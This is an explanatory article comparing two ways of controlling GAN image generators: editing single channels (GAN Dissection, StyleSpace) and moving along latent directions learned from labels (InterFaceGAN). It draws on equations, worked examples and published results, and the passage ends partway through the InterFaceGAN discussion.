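# Controlling GAN image generators through channels or latent directions

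## Where a GAN generator can be edited

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other on a collection of images. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the collection and not from the generator. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the arrangement in 2014, and De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, write its objective as

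min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is a random latent code, G(z) is the image the generator makes from z, and D is the discriminator's output. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it, which pushes the generated images to look more like the real ones. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila et al., 2017) describes the discriminator as a loss function that is discarded once the generator is ready.

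A trained generator is a fixed function from codes to images, usually with no input marked "smile" or "tree". To make the same face smile, someone can add a multiple of a fixed vector, called a latent direction, to the code, or change the value of a single channel inside the generator. Researchers have tried both methods. Comparing them is relevant to whether a neural network's own channels form a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that architecture or training makes different from any rotated set.

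Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have displaced GANs in most image generation. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, dates the shift to around 2020. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, write that GANs remain relevant because they make an image in a single pass and allow fine-grained latent control. GANs allow this control because one vector determines the whole image, apart from some noise, while a diffusion model spreads the work over many layers and has a different internal state at every timestep (Schaerf, 2025). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, rate diffusion models higher on image quality but find their latent directions less well aligned with recognisable attributes.

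Some current work uses a GAN to control the edit and another model to render the image. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes single-channel edits from a GAN and trains a network to reproduce their effect inside a diffusion model, which renders real photographs more faithfully than a GAN does. GANs are also used as scientific tools. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) reports a search for channels that open and close the mouth and eyes of generated monkey faces.

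### How the latent code enters

A convolutional generator builds its image from feature maps, which are grids with one number per location. Each layer outputs a stack of these maps, and each map in the stack is called a channel, or unit. The possible edits depend on how the latent code enters the generator, which differs across three designs.

In the Progressive GAN of Karras and colleagues, the first convolution takes a code z of 512 numbers and outputs 512 maps of 4×4 locations. Later layers repeatedly double the grid's width and height and eventually reduce the number of maps, until there are 16 maps of 1,024×1,024 locations. A last convolution combines these into red, green and blue. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) writes such a generator as y₁ = G₁(z) followed by yᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), where yᵢ is the output of layer i, so every layer after the first receives the code only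 through the output of the layer before it. An editor can change z, which alters the output of every layer, or change the maps directly.

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, gave the later layers direct access to the latent code z, so that yᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁, z). Their BigGAN splits z into chunks of 20 numbers. The 128-pixel version has six chunks, one for the first layer and one for each of the five blocks that follow, and the 512-pixel version has eight. Each block joins its chunk to a vector that encodes the image's class, such as a breed of dog. A linear map then turns the result into a gain and a bias for every channel, which the block uses to scale and shift its normalised feature maps. A variant, BigGAN-deep, gives its whole 128-number code to every block.

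Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, removed the input layer. Their StyleGAN starts every image from the same learned constant, a 4×4 grid with 512 channels. An eight-layer mapping network converts the code z, again 512 numbers, into a second code w of the same length. For each layer of the generator, a separate affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) then converts w into styles that control that layer's channels. StyleGAN and its successor also add random noise at every layer, which determines details like the placement of individual hairs.

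Codes z follow a fixed random distribution, and the share of codes that yield a given combination of attributes has to match that combination's share of the training data. Karras and colleagues give the example of a set of faces that contains no long-haired men. Because no part of z can correspond to the missing combination, the relation between codes and attributes becomes curved, and a straight step in z tends to change several attributes together. No fixed distribution governs w, so the mapping network can undo much of the curvature. This is a reason to expect straight directions to work better in w than in z, though how much better has to be measured.

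StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, introduced, reduced the styles to one number per channel. The original StyleGAN had used two, a scale and a shift. Write c_ijk for the convolution weight that links input map i to output map j at position k of the filter. The style sᵢ multiplies every weight that reads from map i:

c′_ijk = sᵢ · c_ijk

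which has the same effect as multiplying the whole of map i by sᵢ. A second step, demodulation, divides the weights of each output map j by their overall size, √(Σ c′_ijk² + ε), where the sum runs over i and k and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of that division, doubling all the styles of such a layer together changes almost nothing. Raising a single style increases the contribution of its channel and slightly reduces that of the others, so what matters is the size of a style relative to its neighbours.

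### Four spaces and their sizes

These steps give StyleGAN2 four spaces in which to describe an image. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, count their dimensions for the version that outputs 1,024×1,024 pixels:

| Space | Dimensions | What a point in it is |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | the random input code z |
| W | 512 | the mapped code w, the same for all layers |
| W+ | 9,216 | 18 separate codes of 512 numbers, one per layer |
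| S (StyleSpace) | 9,088 | all the styles of all the layers |

Ordinary sampling stays within W because all 18 layers receive the same w. Researchers use W+ to mix the coarse structure of one image with the fine detail of another, and to find codes that reproduce a real photograph.

Of the 9,088 style channels in S, 6,048 scale feature maps in the main convolutions. The other 3,040 belong to the colour-output layers, the small convolutions that convert feature maps to red, green and blue at each resolution. Early layers have 512 style channels each, while the last convolution has 32.

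### Forcing a unit and rescaling a channel

"Editing a channel" can mean two different operations. The first is overwriting feature maps. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses this method because it works on Progressive GANs, which have no styles. It splits the generator at some layer, where r = h(z) denotes the feature maps and x = f(r) the image that the remaining layers make from them. For a chosen set of units U and locations P, it sets the entries of r to zero, which is called ablation, or to a constant k, which is called insertion. The other entries keep their values, and the remaining layers run as usual.

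A style rescales a channel by the same factor everywhere in the image, so it cannot pick locations. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 3, 1, 0 at four places. Doubling its scale gives 0, 6, 2, 0. This strengthens the pattern the network has already computed for this image, but the zeros stay at zero. Forcing a value replaces whatever the network computed at a chosen place, so it can add activity where there was none. For example, forcing the first value to 5 gives 5, 3, 1, 0.

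In the first StyleGAN paper, Karras and colleagues use the uniform scaling to explain why styles control properties of the whole image, such as pose and lighting. A style edit can still have a local visible effect, since rescaling a channel that is active only around the mouth changes little elsewhere. The feature map determines where that effect appears, whereas Bau and colleagues' method lets the editor choose the location.

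### Latent directions and channel edits in the same space

For StyleGAN2 the contrast between latent directions and style channels is smaller than it looks, because both come down to adding a vector to the styles. Stack the affine maps of all the layers into a single one, s = Aw + b. The matrix A has 9,088 rows, one for each style, and 512 columns, one for each number in w. Now take a step of size α along a direction n in W:

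A(w + αn) + b = s + αAn

The change in the styles is therefore Δs = αAn. Both b and w cancel, so the same step in w changes the styles by the same amounts whatever the starting image. But a fixed step in z changes them by different amounts depending on the starting point, because the mapping network is not linear. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, a single-channel edit is Δs = αeᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

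The two edits differ in how many entries of Δs are nonzero. The channel edit has only one, the fewest possible. The edit along a W direction is usually dense, because every style is a weighted sum of all 512 numbers in w and stays unchanged only if its row of A is perpendicular to n. It is possible to choose n so that 511 styles stay unchanged, but with a generic matrix of this shape, the other 8,577 would still change.

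A generator with two numbers in w and three style channels shows the obstacle in miniature. Let

A = [[2, 0], [0, 1], [1, 1]]

so that a step n = (n₁, n₂) changes the three styles by 2n₁, n₂ and n₁ + n₂. To move the first style alone, the second change must be zero, which requires n₂ = 0. The third must be zero as well, which then requires n₁ = 0, and now the first style does not move either. No step in W does the job. The same reasoning rules out moving only the second style or only the third. Every change that W can produce here satisfies one equation, third = ½ × first + second, and so lies on a plane inside the three-dimensional space of styles. W can still manage some fairly sparse edits: the step (1, −1) gives (2, −1, 0) and leaves the third channel alone. In the real generator the reachable set has at most 512 dimensions out of 9,088.

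S contains every edit that W can make and many that W cannot, but these edits only rescale channels. Forcing a unit's activation at chosen locations is generally not a direction in S, because the styles act the same way at every location in a feature map.

W+ falls in between. Suppose that in the toy generator the first two channels belong to one layer and the third to another, and that each layer has its own code. The first layer's matrix is then [[2, 0], [0, 1]], which is invertible, and the step (½, 0) in that layer's code moves the first style by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. In StyleGAN2, six of the 18 codes each feed one convolution with 512 channels, according to Wu and colleagues' list of layers, so 512 numbers set 512 styles. If the square matrix that maps the code to the styles is invertible, then for each of those styles, some step in W+ moves it alone.

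Elsewhere, whether an edit can change a single channel depends on the layer. Four of the codes each serve both a convolution and a colour-output layer, so 512 numbers set 1,024 styles and a single-channel edit is generally impossible. At best, an editor can change one feature-map channel without changing the other styles of its convolution, but the colour styles at that resolution still shift. The last layers have more numbers than they need, with 512 setting as few as 64 styles. Across all layers, W+ can cover at most 7,040 of the 9,088 dimensions of S, even though W+ has more numbers than S.

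Wu and colleagues observe that single coordinates of W+ are usually entangled, because each one affects the styles of an entire layer. This is compatible with the inversion argument, which relies on combining many coordinates so that their effects on the unwanted styles cancel. Härkönen and colleagues use the layer structure more simply, applying a W direction to a few layers and leaving the codes of the others unchanged. This makes the edit sparser without isolating any channel.

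### What a good control would do

Sparsity describes the edit inside the network. Whether the picture changes in the intended way is a separate matter, and there are three properties to ask for:

- A control is disentangled if it changes one attribute of the image and leaves the others as they were.
- A control is localized if its visible effect stays within one region of the image.
- A control is causally reliable if switching it on and off dependably makes the change it is named for appear and disappear.

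A control can have one of these properties and lack another. A head-rotation control may be well disentangled but can hardly be localized, because turning the head moves most of the face. An edit confined to the mouth is localized, but it might add lipstick and a smile together, which would make it entangled.

A channel can track an object without producing it, so causal reliability needs its own test. Bau and colleagues raise this concern about units whose activity coincides with an object, such as the trees in a picture. To test such units, they generate each image twice, once with the units forced on and once with them forced off, and take the mean difference in how much of the object appears. They call this the average causal effect.

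"Disentangled" can also describe a whole space. Following earlier work, Wu and colleagues call a space perfectly disentangled if each dimension controls a single attribute and each attribute is controlled by a single dimension. A space that scores well by this standard can still contain channels that make poor controls, and a good direction can exist in a space that scores badly.

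## The case for channels: dissected units and style channels

A GAN learns from pictures that have no labels for things like ovens or smiles, so the generator could spread the information for drawing an oven over all the channels of a layer. Bau and colleagues point out that this information must be somewhere in the feature maps, since the later layers make the whole image from them. They wanted to know how the maps encode it, and in particular whether an object depends almost entirely on a small set of units.

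If a single channel consistently controls one kind of visual content, channels are convenient for editing. An editor can search the existing channels instead of learning a new direction, and a channel that produces trees in one image should produce them in the next. The evidence comes mainly from two searches. Bau and colleagues looked for objects in Progressive GANs, and Wu and colleagues looked for facial attributes in StyleGAN2.

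### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues' first step, dissection, compares the places where a unit is active with the places where an object appears. They generate an image, take the feature map of one unit and enlarge it to the size of the image. The pixels where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold form one mask. A second mask comes from a segmentation network, a separate model that assigns each pixel of a picture to an object class. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks:

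IoU(u, c) = E|(r↑ᵤ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(r↑ᵤ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|

Here r↑ᵤ is the enlarged map of unit u, t is the threshold, s_c(x) is the segmentation mask for class c in image x, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The numerator is the average area that lies in both masks, and the denominator is the average area that lies in at least one. If a table covers 100 pixels, the unit's mask covers 80 and the two share 45, then the union is 135 and the IoU is 0.33. A unit that is also active in pictures without tables scores lower, because its active pixels there enlarge the union.

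Bau and colleagues choose a threshold for each pair of unit and class. Using separate images, they pick the value that maximises the mutual information of the two masks divided by their joint entropy. They then name each unit after the class with the highest IoU. The segmentation network covers 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials, and the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object serve as further classes.

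In a generator of dining rooms, unit 65 of the third layer matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit was probably not matching a fixed pattern of pixels. In a generator of living rooms, unit 37 of the fourth layer matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

The coarseness of the maps helps explain why these scores look low for a match. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines generators whose fourth layer has 8×8 maps and whose images have 256×256 pixels. Each map location therefore covers a block of 32×32 pixels, which is too large to trace the edge of a table. The segmentation used for comparison is also imprecise, since the network that produces it reaches a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

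When Bau and colleagues compare whole generators, they count a unit if its pixel accuracy exceeds 0.75 and its IoU exceeds 0.05, a much lower IoU than 0.34. Two masks of equal size reach an IoU of 0.05 when they share slightly less than a tenth of their area. A "sofa unit" may therefore match sofas closely or only weakly.

### How many units a concept has

In the third layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In the fourth layer of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas, so an editor looking for a single sofa unit would find 65 candidates.

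What units match also depends on their layer. Bau and colleagues dissected all 14 internal layers of the living-room generator. In the first layer, almost no units matched objects, though two tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, and from layer 10 on, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. A kitchen generator in the 2020 paper showed a similar peak at layer 5, with 19 units for objects, 41 for parts of objects, six for colours and one for a material. Classifiers, which assign labels to images, have the opposite arrangement. In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected for comparison, object units were most common in the last convolutional layer.

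Object units also become more common as generators improve. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of images raised the number of object, part and material types with a matching unit by more than 40%. Normalising the generator's feature maps at each location then raised the number of matching units by another 19%. In a bedroom generator, the number of matching units increased during training, which suggests that the network learns object units. Part of the increase may come from the way units are matched, however, because the segmentation network makes more mistakes on distorted pictures, and poor generators produce more of them.

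A test with people avoids that problem. For each of the 512 units in the fourth layer of a living-room generator, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers the image patches that activated the unit most and asked for one or two words. The workers gave 3,728 labels, five to nine per unit. For 201 units, at least half of the labels were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". Dissection also gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and its label matched the workers' word for 104 of them. Most of its other labels were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". In a second group of workers, most raters accepted the automatic label for 149 of the 154 units.

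Dissection missed some units that people could name. One responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation network has no class. People also made mistakes, because they saw only the top 20 images. They called one unit "sofa", but across 1,000 images it responded mostly to ceilings.

The test supports the case for channels, since it found 201 nameable units in one layer, far more than a few isolated cases. But the other 311, about 60% of the layer, got no consistent word. They might respond to things that are hard to describe in a word or two, or to mixtures of several things.

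Even when a unit clearly matches a feature, other units may also help produce that feature. In the kitchen generator, the peak activation of unit 314 predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture has a large window, on a test set where half the pictures had one. Bau and colleagues also found pictures with large windows in which the unit stayed inactive, and they suggest that other units can make windows too. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found similar flexibility in a face generator by grouping filters according to their contribution to image features and removing whole groups. The generator produced blonde people without the brown-hair group and brunettes without the blonde group. It still made plausible faces without the filters for teeth.

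### From matching units to causal sets

A matching unit need not cause the object it matches, and an object may need several units together. In their second step, Bau and colleagues therefore search for a set of units U with a large average causal effect (ACE) on a class c:

δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here x_i is the image with the units inserted at the constant k, and x_a is the image with them ablated. The average runs over random codes and locations in the feature map. Bau and colleagues divide the difference by how often the class appears in unedited images, which makes rare and common objects comparable. If trees appear at 30% of the tested locations with the units on, 5% with them off and 20% normally, the ACE is (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.20 = 1.25.

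Testing every set is impossible, since there are about 4×10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead, each unit gets a weight αᵤ between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the intervention acts on it. With r for the activations at the chosen locations and ⊙ for multiplication channel by channel, the two interventions become

partial ablation: (1 − α) ⊙ r

partial insertion: α ⊙ k + (1 − α) ⊙ r

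For a unit with activation 4, a constant k of 10 and a weight of 0.25, partial ablation gives 3 and partial insertion gives 2.5 + 3 = 5.5. A weight of 1 gives full ablation, with a value of 0, and full insertion, with a value of 10. A weight of 0 leaves the activation at 4 in both cases, so the unit adds nothing to the measured difference.

Because the weights vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust all of them together. It looks for

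α* = argmin_α ( −δ(α→c) + λ‖α‖₂ ), with α in [0,1]^d

where d is the number of units in the layer. The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second is an L2 penalty, the length of the weight vector multiplied by a constant λ, and it makes the use of more units costly. Every step samples new codes and locations, and then clamps any weight that has left the range back to 0 or 1.

Several practical choices shape the result:

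- The constant k holds each unit's average activation at places where the object is present. Setting every unit at a location to k tends to produce the object strongly, and the optimisation looks for a subset that is enough.
- Most locations are uninformative for a rare object. In church scenes, for example, doors do not appear in the sky. Half of the training locations therefore already contain the object, and the other half lack it but would show it if all units were set to k.
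- The weights start from the dissection scores. Each unit's initial weight is its IoU for the class, divided by the highest IoU that any unit reaches.
- At the end, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero.

Bau and colleagues fixed the number of units at 20 so that they could compare classes and models on equal terms. This is the main reason the sets are small, because an L2 penalty shrinks weights without favouring exact zeros. The number 20 is not an estimate of how many units a tree needs.

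In church scenes, turning off the units this procedure ranked highest removed more of the trees than turning off the same number of units with the highest IoU. By turning off other sets of 20 units, Bau and colleagues erased people and curtains from conference rooms and repaired visible flaws in generated images.

Ranking units by IoU alone can still find ones that control the image. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked units this way, and removing the top 20 tree units cut the tree pixels in church scenes by 53.3%. They also used this ranking to build a painting program with a palette of concepts such as trees, doors and domes, each tied to its 20 highest-IoU units. The program forces those units on where the user paints and sets them to zero where the user erases. The later layers supply the details. For instance, when a user painted a dome over a church steeple, the generator fitted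 one into the building.

### Finding an attribute channel from a few examples

Segmentation works well for objects, which occupy pixels, but less well for attributes like "smiling" or "gray hair", which describe how something looks. For these, Wu and colleagues compare style values. Their method needs only images that have the attribute, typically 10 to 30. InterFaceGAN, which learns a latent direction from labelled images, needs around 10,000 images with the attribute and 10,000 without. Wu and colleagues add that good negative examples are hard to collect, because a fair sample of people who are not blond should include every other hair colour.

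The method first records how the styles vary over the whole generated population, with mean μᵖ and standard deviation σᵖ for each channel. For an example image with styles sᵉ, it computes the normalised deviation

δᵉ = (sᵉ − μᵖ) / σᵖ

Over all the examples, the deviations in channel u have a mean μᵉᵤ and a standard deviation σᵉᵤ. The relevance of the channel is

θᵤ = |μᵉᵤ| / σᵉᵤ

Suppose three images of people with gray hair have deviations of 1, 2 and 3 in one channel. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is about 0.8 and θ is about 2.4. In another channel the deviations are 0, 0 and 6. The mean is also 2, but the standard deviation is about 2.8 and θ is only 0.7. The first channel ranks higher because all three images deviate in it, while only one image deviates in the second.

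The population's standard deviation σᵖ appears in both μᵉᵤ and σᵉᵤ, so it cancels. θ is therefore the distance between the examples' average style and the population's average, divided by the spread among the examples. Multiplying θ by the square root of the number of examples gives the t-statistic for testing whether the examples differ from the population average. θ measures how consistent a difference is, so a small but very uniform difference can outrank a large, variable one. A channel with a mean deviation of 0.3 and a spread of 0.1 gets a θ of 3, higher than either channel in the example.

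A high θ also does not show that the channel controls the attribute. People with gray hair tend to be old, so channels for wrinkles may also have a high θ for gray hair. Wu and colleagues determined which candidate channels control the attribute by changing them one at a time and looking at the pictures.

### Which attributes have a channel

For the main test, Wu and colleagues used a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs. They started with the 40 attributes of CelebA, a labelled set of celebrity faces, and dropped 14. Nine of these were rare in the generated images, two were too subjective, such as "attractive", and three were intermediate states, such as a slightly open mouth. For each of the remaining 26, classifiers picked 1,000 generated faces that clearly had the attribute. Wu and colleagues then ranked the 6,048 style channels that scale feature maps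 and checked the top 30 by hand.

They found at least one disentangled single-channel control for 16 of the 26 attributes. For 14 of the 16, the channel with the highest θ was a correct one. The exceptions were sideburns, where the correct channel ranked second, and hats, where it ranked seventh.

Some channels control very specific attributes. Channel 501 of layer 6, which has a grid of 16×16 locations, controls smiling. Channel 286 of layer 11 (64×64) controls gray hair, and channel 45 of layer 15 (128×128) controls lipstick. The four channels for eyeglasses are all in 8×8 layers. Layers and channels are counted from zero, and the layer count includes the colour-output layers. In these examples, the controls that change shapes are in coarser layers than those that change colours.

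The figure of 16 should be read with care because attributes and channels do not match one to one. Black hair and blond hair share their top channel, number 479 of layer 12. Three of the four channels for a receding hairline are also among the eight for bangs. θ ignores the sign of the deviation, so labels for opposite ends of a scale can lead to the same channel. That may have happened here, since bangs cover the forehead and a receding hairline exposes it. Wu and colleagues also mark the earring channel as entangled with gender and describe the hat channel as controlling hat size.

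No single channel gave disentangled control of ten attributes: "young", "chubby", big nose, big lips, high cheekbones, bags under the eyes, brown hair, straight hair, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows. Wu and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the portraits, such as those between high cheekbones and smiling, and between bags under the eyes and eye size. They found separate channels for wrinkles, eyeglasses and gray hair, all related to age, and concluded that changing apparent age takes several channels together.

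The lack of a single channel for "young" is therefore a weak objection to channels. Separate controls are better for removing wrinkles while keeping the hair colour, but a single slider for age needs a combination of channels, which is by definition a direction.

The search missed channels for the two eyebrow attributes. Another of Wu and colleagues' methods, which identifies channels that act within one region of the face, found one for each. The search may also have missed a channel for brown hair. If one channel runs from black to blond, brown would lie near the middle, and a score based on distance from the average would miss it. So at least 18 attributes have a channel, though this search found only 16.

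There is less evidence for small example sets than for the channels. Wu and colleagues drew random sets of 10, 20 and 30 positive examples for three attributes (sideburns, smiling and gray hair) and counted a success when a verified channel ranked in the top five. The success rate rose with more examples, and it exceeded 92% with 20 examples when they searched only channels active in the relevant part of the face. But all three attributes already had a verified channel, so the test does not show how often the method would mislead someone looking for an attribute that has none.

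### Choosing channels by their effect

Measuring what each channel does can automate Wu and colleagues' manual check. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced AttFind, which does this to explain the decisions of image classifiers. AttFind raises and lowers each style channel of each test image in turn and records how the classifier's score changes. It discards channels that increase the score whether they are raised or lowered, and picks the remaining channel with the largest average effect. Then it sets aside the images for which that channel was enough and repeats the search on the rest. *Explaining in Style* describes the average effect as an estimate of the average causal effect, the quantity that Bau and colleagues maximise for sets of units.

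The two ways of choosing channels give very different results. *Explaining in Style* measured how often changes to at most ten channels reversed a classifier's decision, on 1,000 images per task. Both columns below use a StyleGAN2 whose training did not involve the classifier:

| Classifier | Channels chosen by Wu and colleagues' score | Channels chosen by measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% |
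| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% |
| Cat or dog | 1.0% | 15.7% |
| Healthy or diseased retina | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison clearly shows that channels correlated with a label often have little influence on a classifier's decision. It is weaker evidence about visual editing, because AttFind selects channels by the same effect that the test measures, and classifiers have biases. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier can miss lipstick on a man's face, so a channel that changes a face's apparent gender might change the lipstick score without adding lipstick.

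The retina result shows a more basic limit, which is that channels can only produce variations the generator has learned to draw. The generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy-looking retinas, so no channel could add signs of disease. When the classifier was included in training, ten channels were enough to reverse the decision on every retina image, and the share of decisions reversed rose to 66.7% for wild cats and 91.2% for leaves. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a later application of the method to medical images.

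*Explaining in Style* also tested whether people can tell what a channel does. Participants saw two animations of one channel's effect, then picked which of two new animations showed the same channel. For perceived gender, they were right 96% of the time with the paper's channels and 78% with channels chosen using Wu and colleagues' score. For cats and dogs, the figures were 93% and 65%, and for leaves they were almost the same. The paper's channels came from generators trained with the classifier, so the choice of channels explains only part of the gap.

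Other participants described the change in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" for the top channel of the perceived-age classifier. Their descriptions all shared a word for all but one of the channels from *Explaining in Style*, but for fewer than half of the channels chosen with Wu and colleagues' score.

### Twenty units or one channel

Bau et al. and Wu et al. both keep the network's own channels as axes and use outside labels only to choose among them. Both obtain controls that stay the same from image to image. Both also begin their search with a correlation, which Bau et al. measure between a unit's activity and an object's location, and Wu et al. between style values and an attribute.

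With Bau and colleagues' set of units, a user can choose where an edit appears, for example by adding a tree to the left of a church and leaving the right side bare. Wu and colleagues' single channel adjusts how gray the hair is, wherever it appears in the image.

These studies do not show that a concept takes 20 channels in a Progressive GAN but only one in StyleGAN2. The Progressive GAN study fixed the number at 20, and Wu and colleagues looked only for controls with a single channel. The studies also used different generators and examined different concepts, mostly whole objects in scenes for the Progressive GAN and facial features for StyleGAN2.

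*Generative Fields* (2025) measured how much each StyleGAN2 style channel changed when one person's face was given another person's pose and expression, without limiting the number of channels in advance. A few channels accounted for most of the change, and the same ones recurred across the tests. This supports the view that meaningful edits depend on few channels. But if the same channels are involved in a range of poses and expressions, each of them affects more than one attribute.

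Channels can also duplicate each other. Sun and colleagues describe thousands of StyleSpace channels with redundant effects. Before transferring any edit to a diffusion model, they group similar channels using an existing method that perturbs each channel and compares the resulting image changes. Wu and colleagues report that their several channels for bangs or hairlines each control a different hairstyle, which is compatible with Sun and colleagues' description because it covers only a handful of channels checked by hand. Because of redundancy, a long list of working channels may contain far fewer distinct controls.

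### Recent uses

Researchers still use style channels in fields where labelled data are scarce. *WBCAtt+* (2026) trained StyleGAN2 on images of white blood cells and used StyleSpace, with example images, to edit the cells' attributes. *Weak Segmentation-Guided GAN for Realistic Color Edition* (2026) shifted a few style channels to change hair colour and compared the results with those of its own method.

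The most detailed recent example is *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, whose authors wanted to separate movements that occur together in natural expressions. A screaming macaque opens its mouth, for instance, but so does a yawning one. They adapted θ in two ways. First, they measured each expression's deviation from neutral faces instead of from the average face, which gave better editing axes. Second, they subtracted one average from another:

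θ_r = (mean θ over expressions with the movement) − (mean θ over expressions without it)

For mouth opening, the expressions with the movement were bared teeth, bark, scream, threat and yawn, and those without it included blinking, lip-smacking and looking to either side. Averaging keeps the score low for a channel relevant only to screams, and the subtraction lowers the score of a channel relevant to every expression. The five highest-scoring channels were selected for mouth opening, and another five for eye closing.

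On test images of 20 animals with 14 expressions, the average value of the five mouth channels separated open mouths from closed ones, and the eye channels did the same for eyes. Changing these channels in a test image moved the mouth and eyes as intended. Some single channels also had recognisable effects, including changing the direction of gaze and the shape of the top of the head.

The expressions in this experiment were unusually uniform because the authors created most of them by transferring the same few animations to many still photographs. Real macaques' expressions vary more, which would increase the spread in the denominator of θ and might make the channels harder to find. The authors used channels only to move single parts of the face. To change a whole expression, or an animal's species, age, sex or head orientation, they used InterFaceGAN to move the latent code along a direction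 learned from labelled images.

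## The case for directions learned from labelled images

The macaque researchers turned to InterFaceGAN for attributes such as age and species, which show in many parts of the face at once. InterFaceGAN treats each attribute as one direction in the latent space and uses labelled images to find it. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) added a fuller study of StyleGAN, including an analysis of its layers.

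### From labels to a direction

The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes and keep the codes. One reason for the large number is that faces with eyeglasses are rare in the Progressive GAN's output.
2. Score every face with a classifier. Shen and colleagues trained one on CelebA to recognise smiling, age, gender and eyeglasses. It also locates five points on the face, which show whether the head is turned left or right.
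3. For each attribute, keep the codes of the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. This removes ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged faces, on which the classifier makes more mistakes.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine (SVM) to 70% of these codes. An SVM looks for the flat boundary that separates two groups with the widest gap. Here its input is the 512 numbers of a code, and its target is "high" or "low".
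5. Take the vector n perpendicular to the boundary, called its normal, and scale it to length 1.

To edit an image, add a multiple of n to its code:

z_edit = z + αn

A positive α strengthens the attribute and a negative α weakens it. The generator needs no retraining. The edits are gradual even though the labels have only two values. For example, the pose labels were "left" and "right", but moving along the pose direction turned heads smoothly, even into profile views that were scarce in the training data.

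Labels can also describe properties other than facial attributes, such as image quality. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 flawed Progressive GAN images by hand and used the labels to fit a direction for quality. Moving along that direction repaired some of the flaws.

### Why a flat boundary can be enough

The method assumes that each yes-or-no attribute has a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, with the attribute present on one side and absent on the other. The signed distance of a code from a hyperplane through the origin is n·z. Shen and colleagues further assume that the attribute's score is proportional to this distance:

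f(g(z)) = λ n·z

Here g is the generator, f is the scoring function and λ is a positive constant. A step of α along n raises the score by λα, whatever the starting face.

A generator is far from linear, so this equation cannot hold for every possible code, but it only has to hold roughly where codes usually fall. The numbers in z are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Because n has length 1, n·z follows the same distribution, so fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from the hyperplane. A typical code is about √512 ≈ 22.6 units from the origin. Nearly all codes therefore lie in a slab around the hyperplane that is thin compared with their distance from the origin, and the score has to be close to linear only across that slab.

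The slab is still wide in the other 511 directions, where the boundary could bend. The argument therefore makes a flat boundary plausible without proving it, and Shen and colleagues tested the assumption on a Progressive GAN. They used the 6,000 confident codes left out of the fit, and then the 480,000 codes that step 3 had set aside:

| Attribute | Confident held-out codes | Remaining 480,000 codes |
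|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

In the first column, a flat boundary separates clear cases almost perfectly. The second column is a harder test, though some of the errors may come from the classifier, which labels ambiguous faces less reliably. The eyeglasses figure in that column is weak evidence because few of these faces wear eyeglasses, so always answering "no eyeglasses" would also be right most of the time.

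The linear model also makes a prediction about pairs of attributes. If z has independent components of variance 1, the scores λ₁n₁·z and λ₂n₂·z have covariance λ₁λ₂(n₁·n₂). Their correlation is therefore n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between the normals. Shen and colleagues measured both quantities:

| Pair | Cosine between normals | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
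| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

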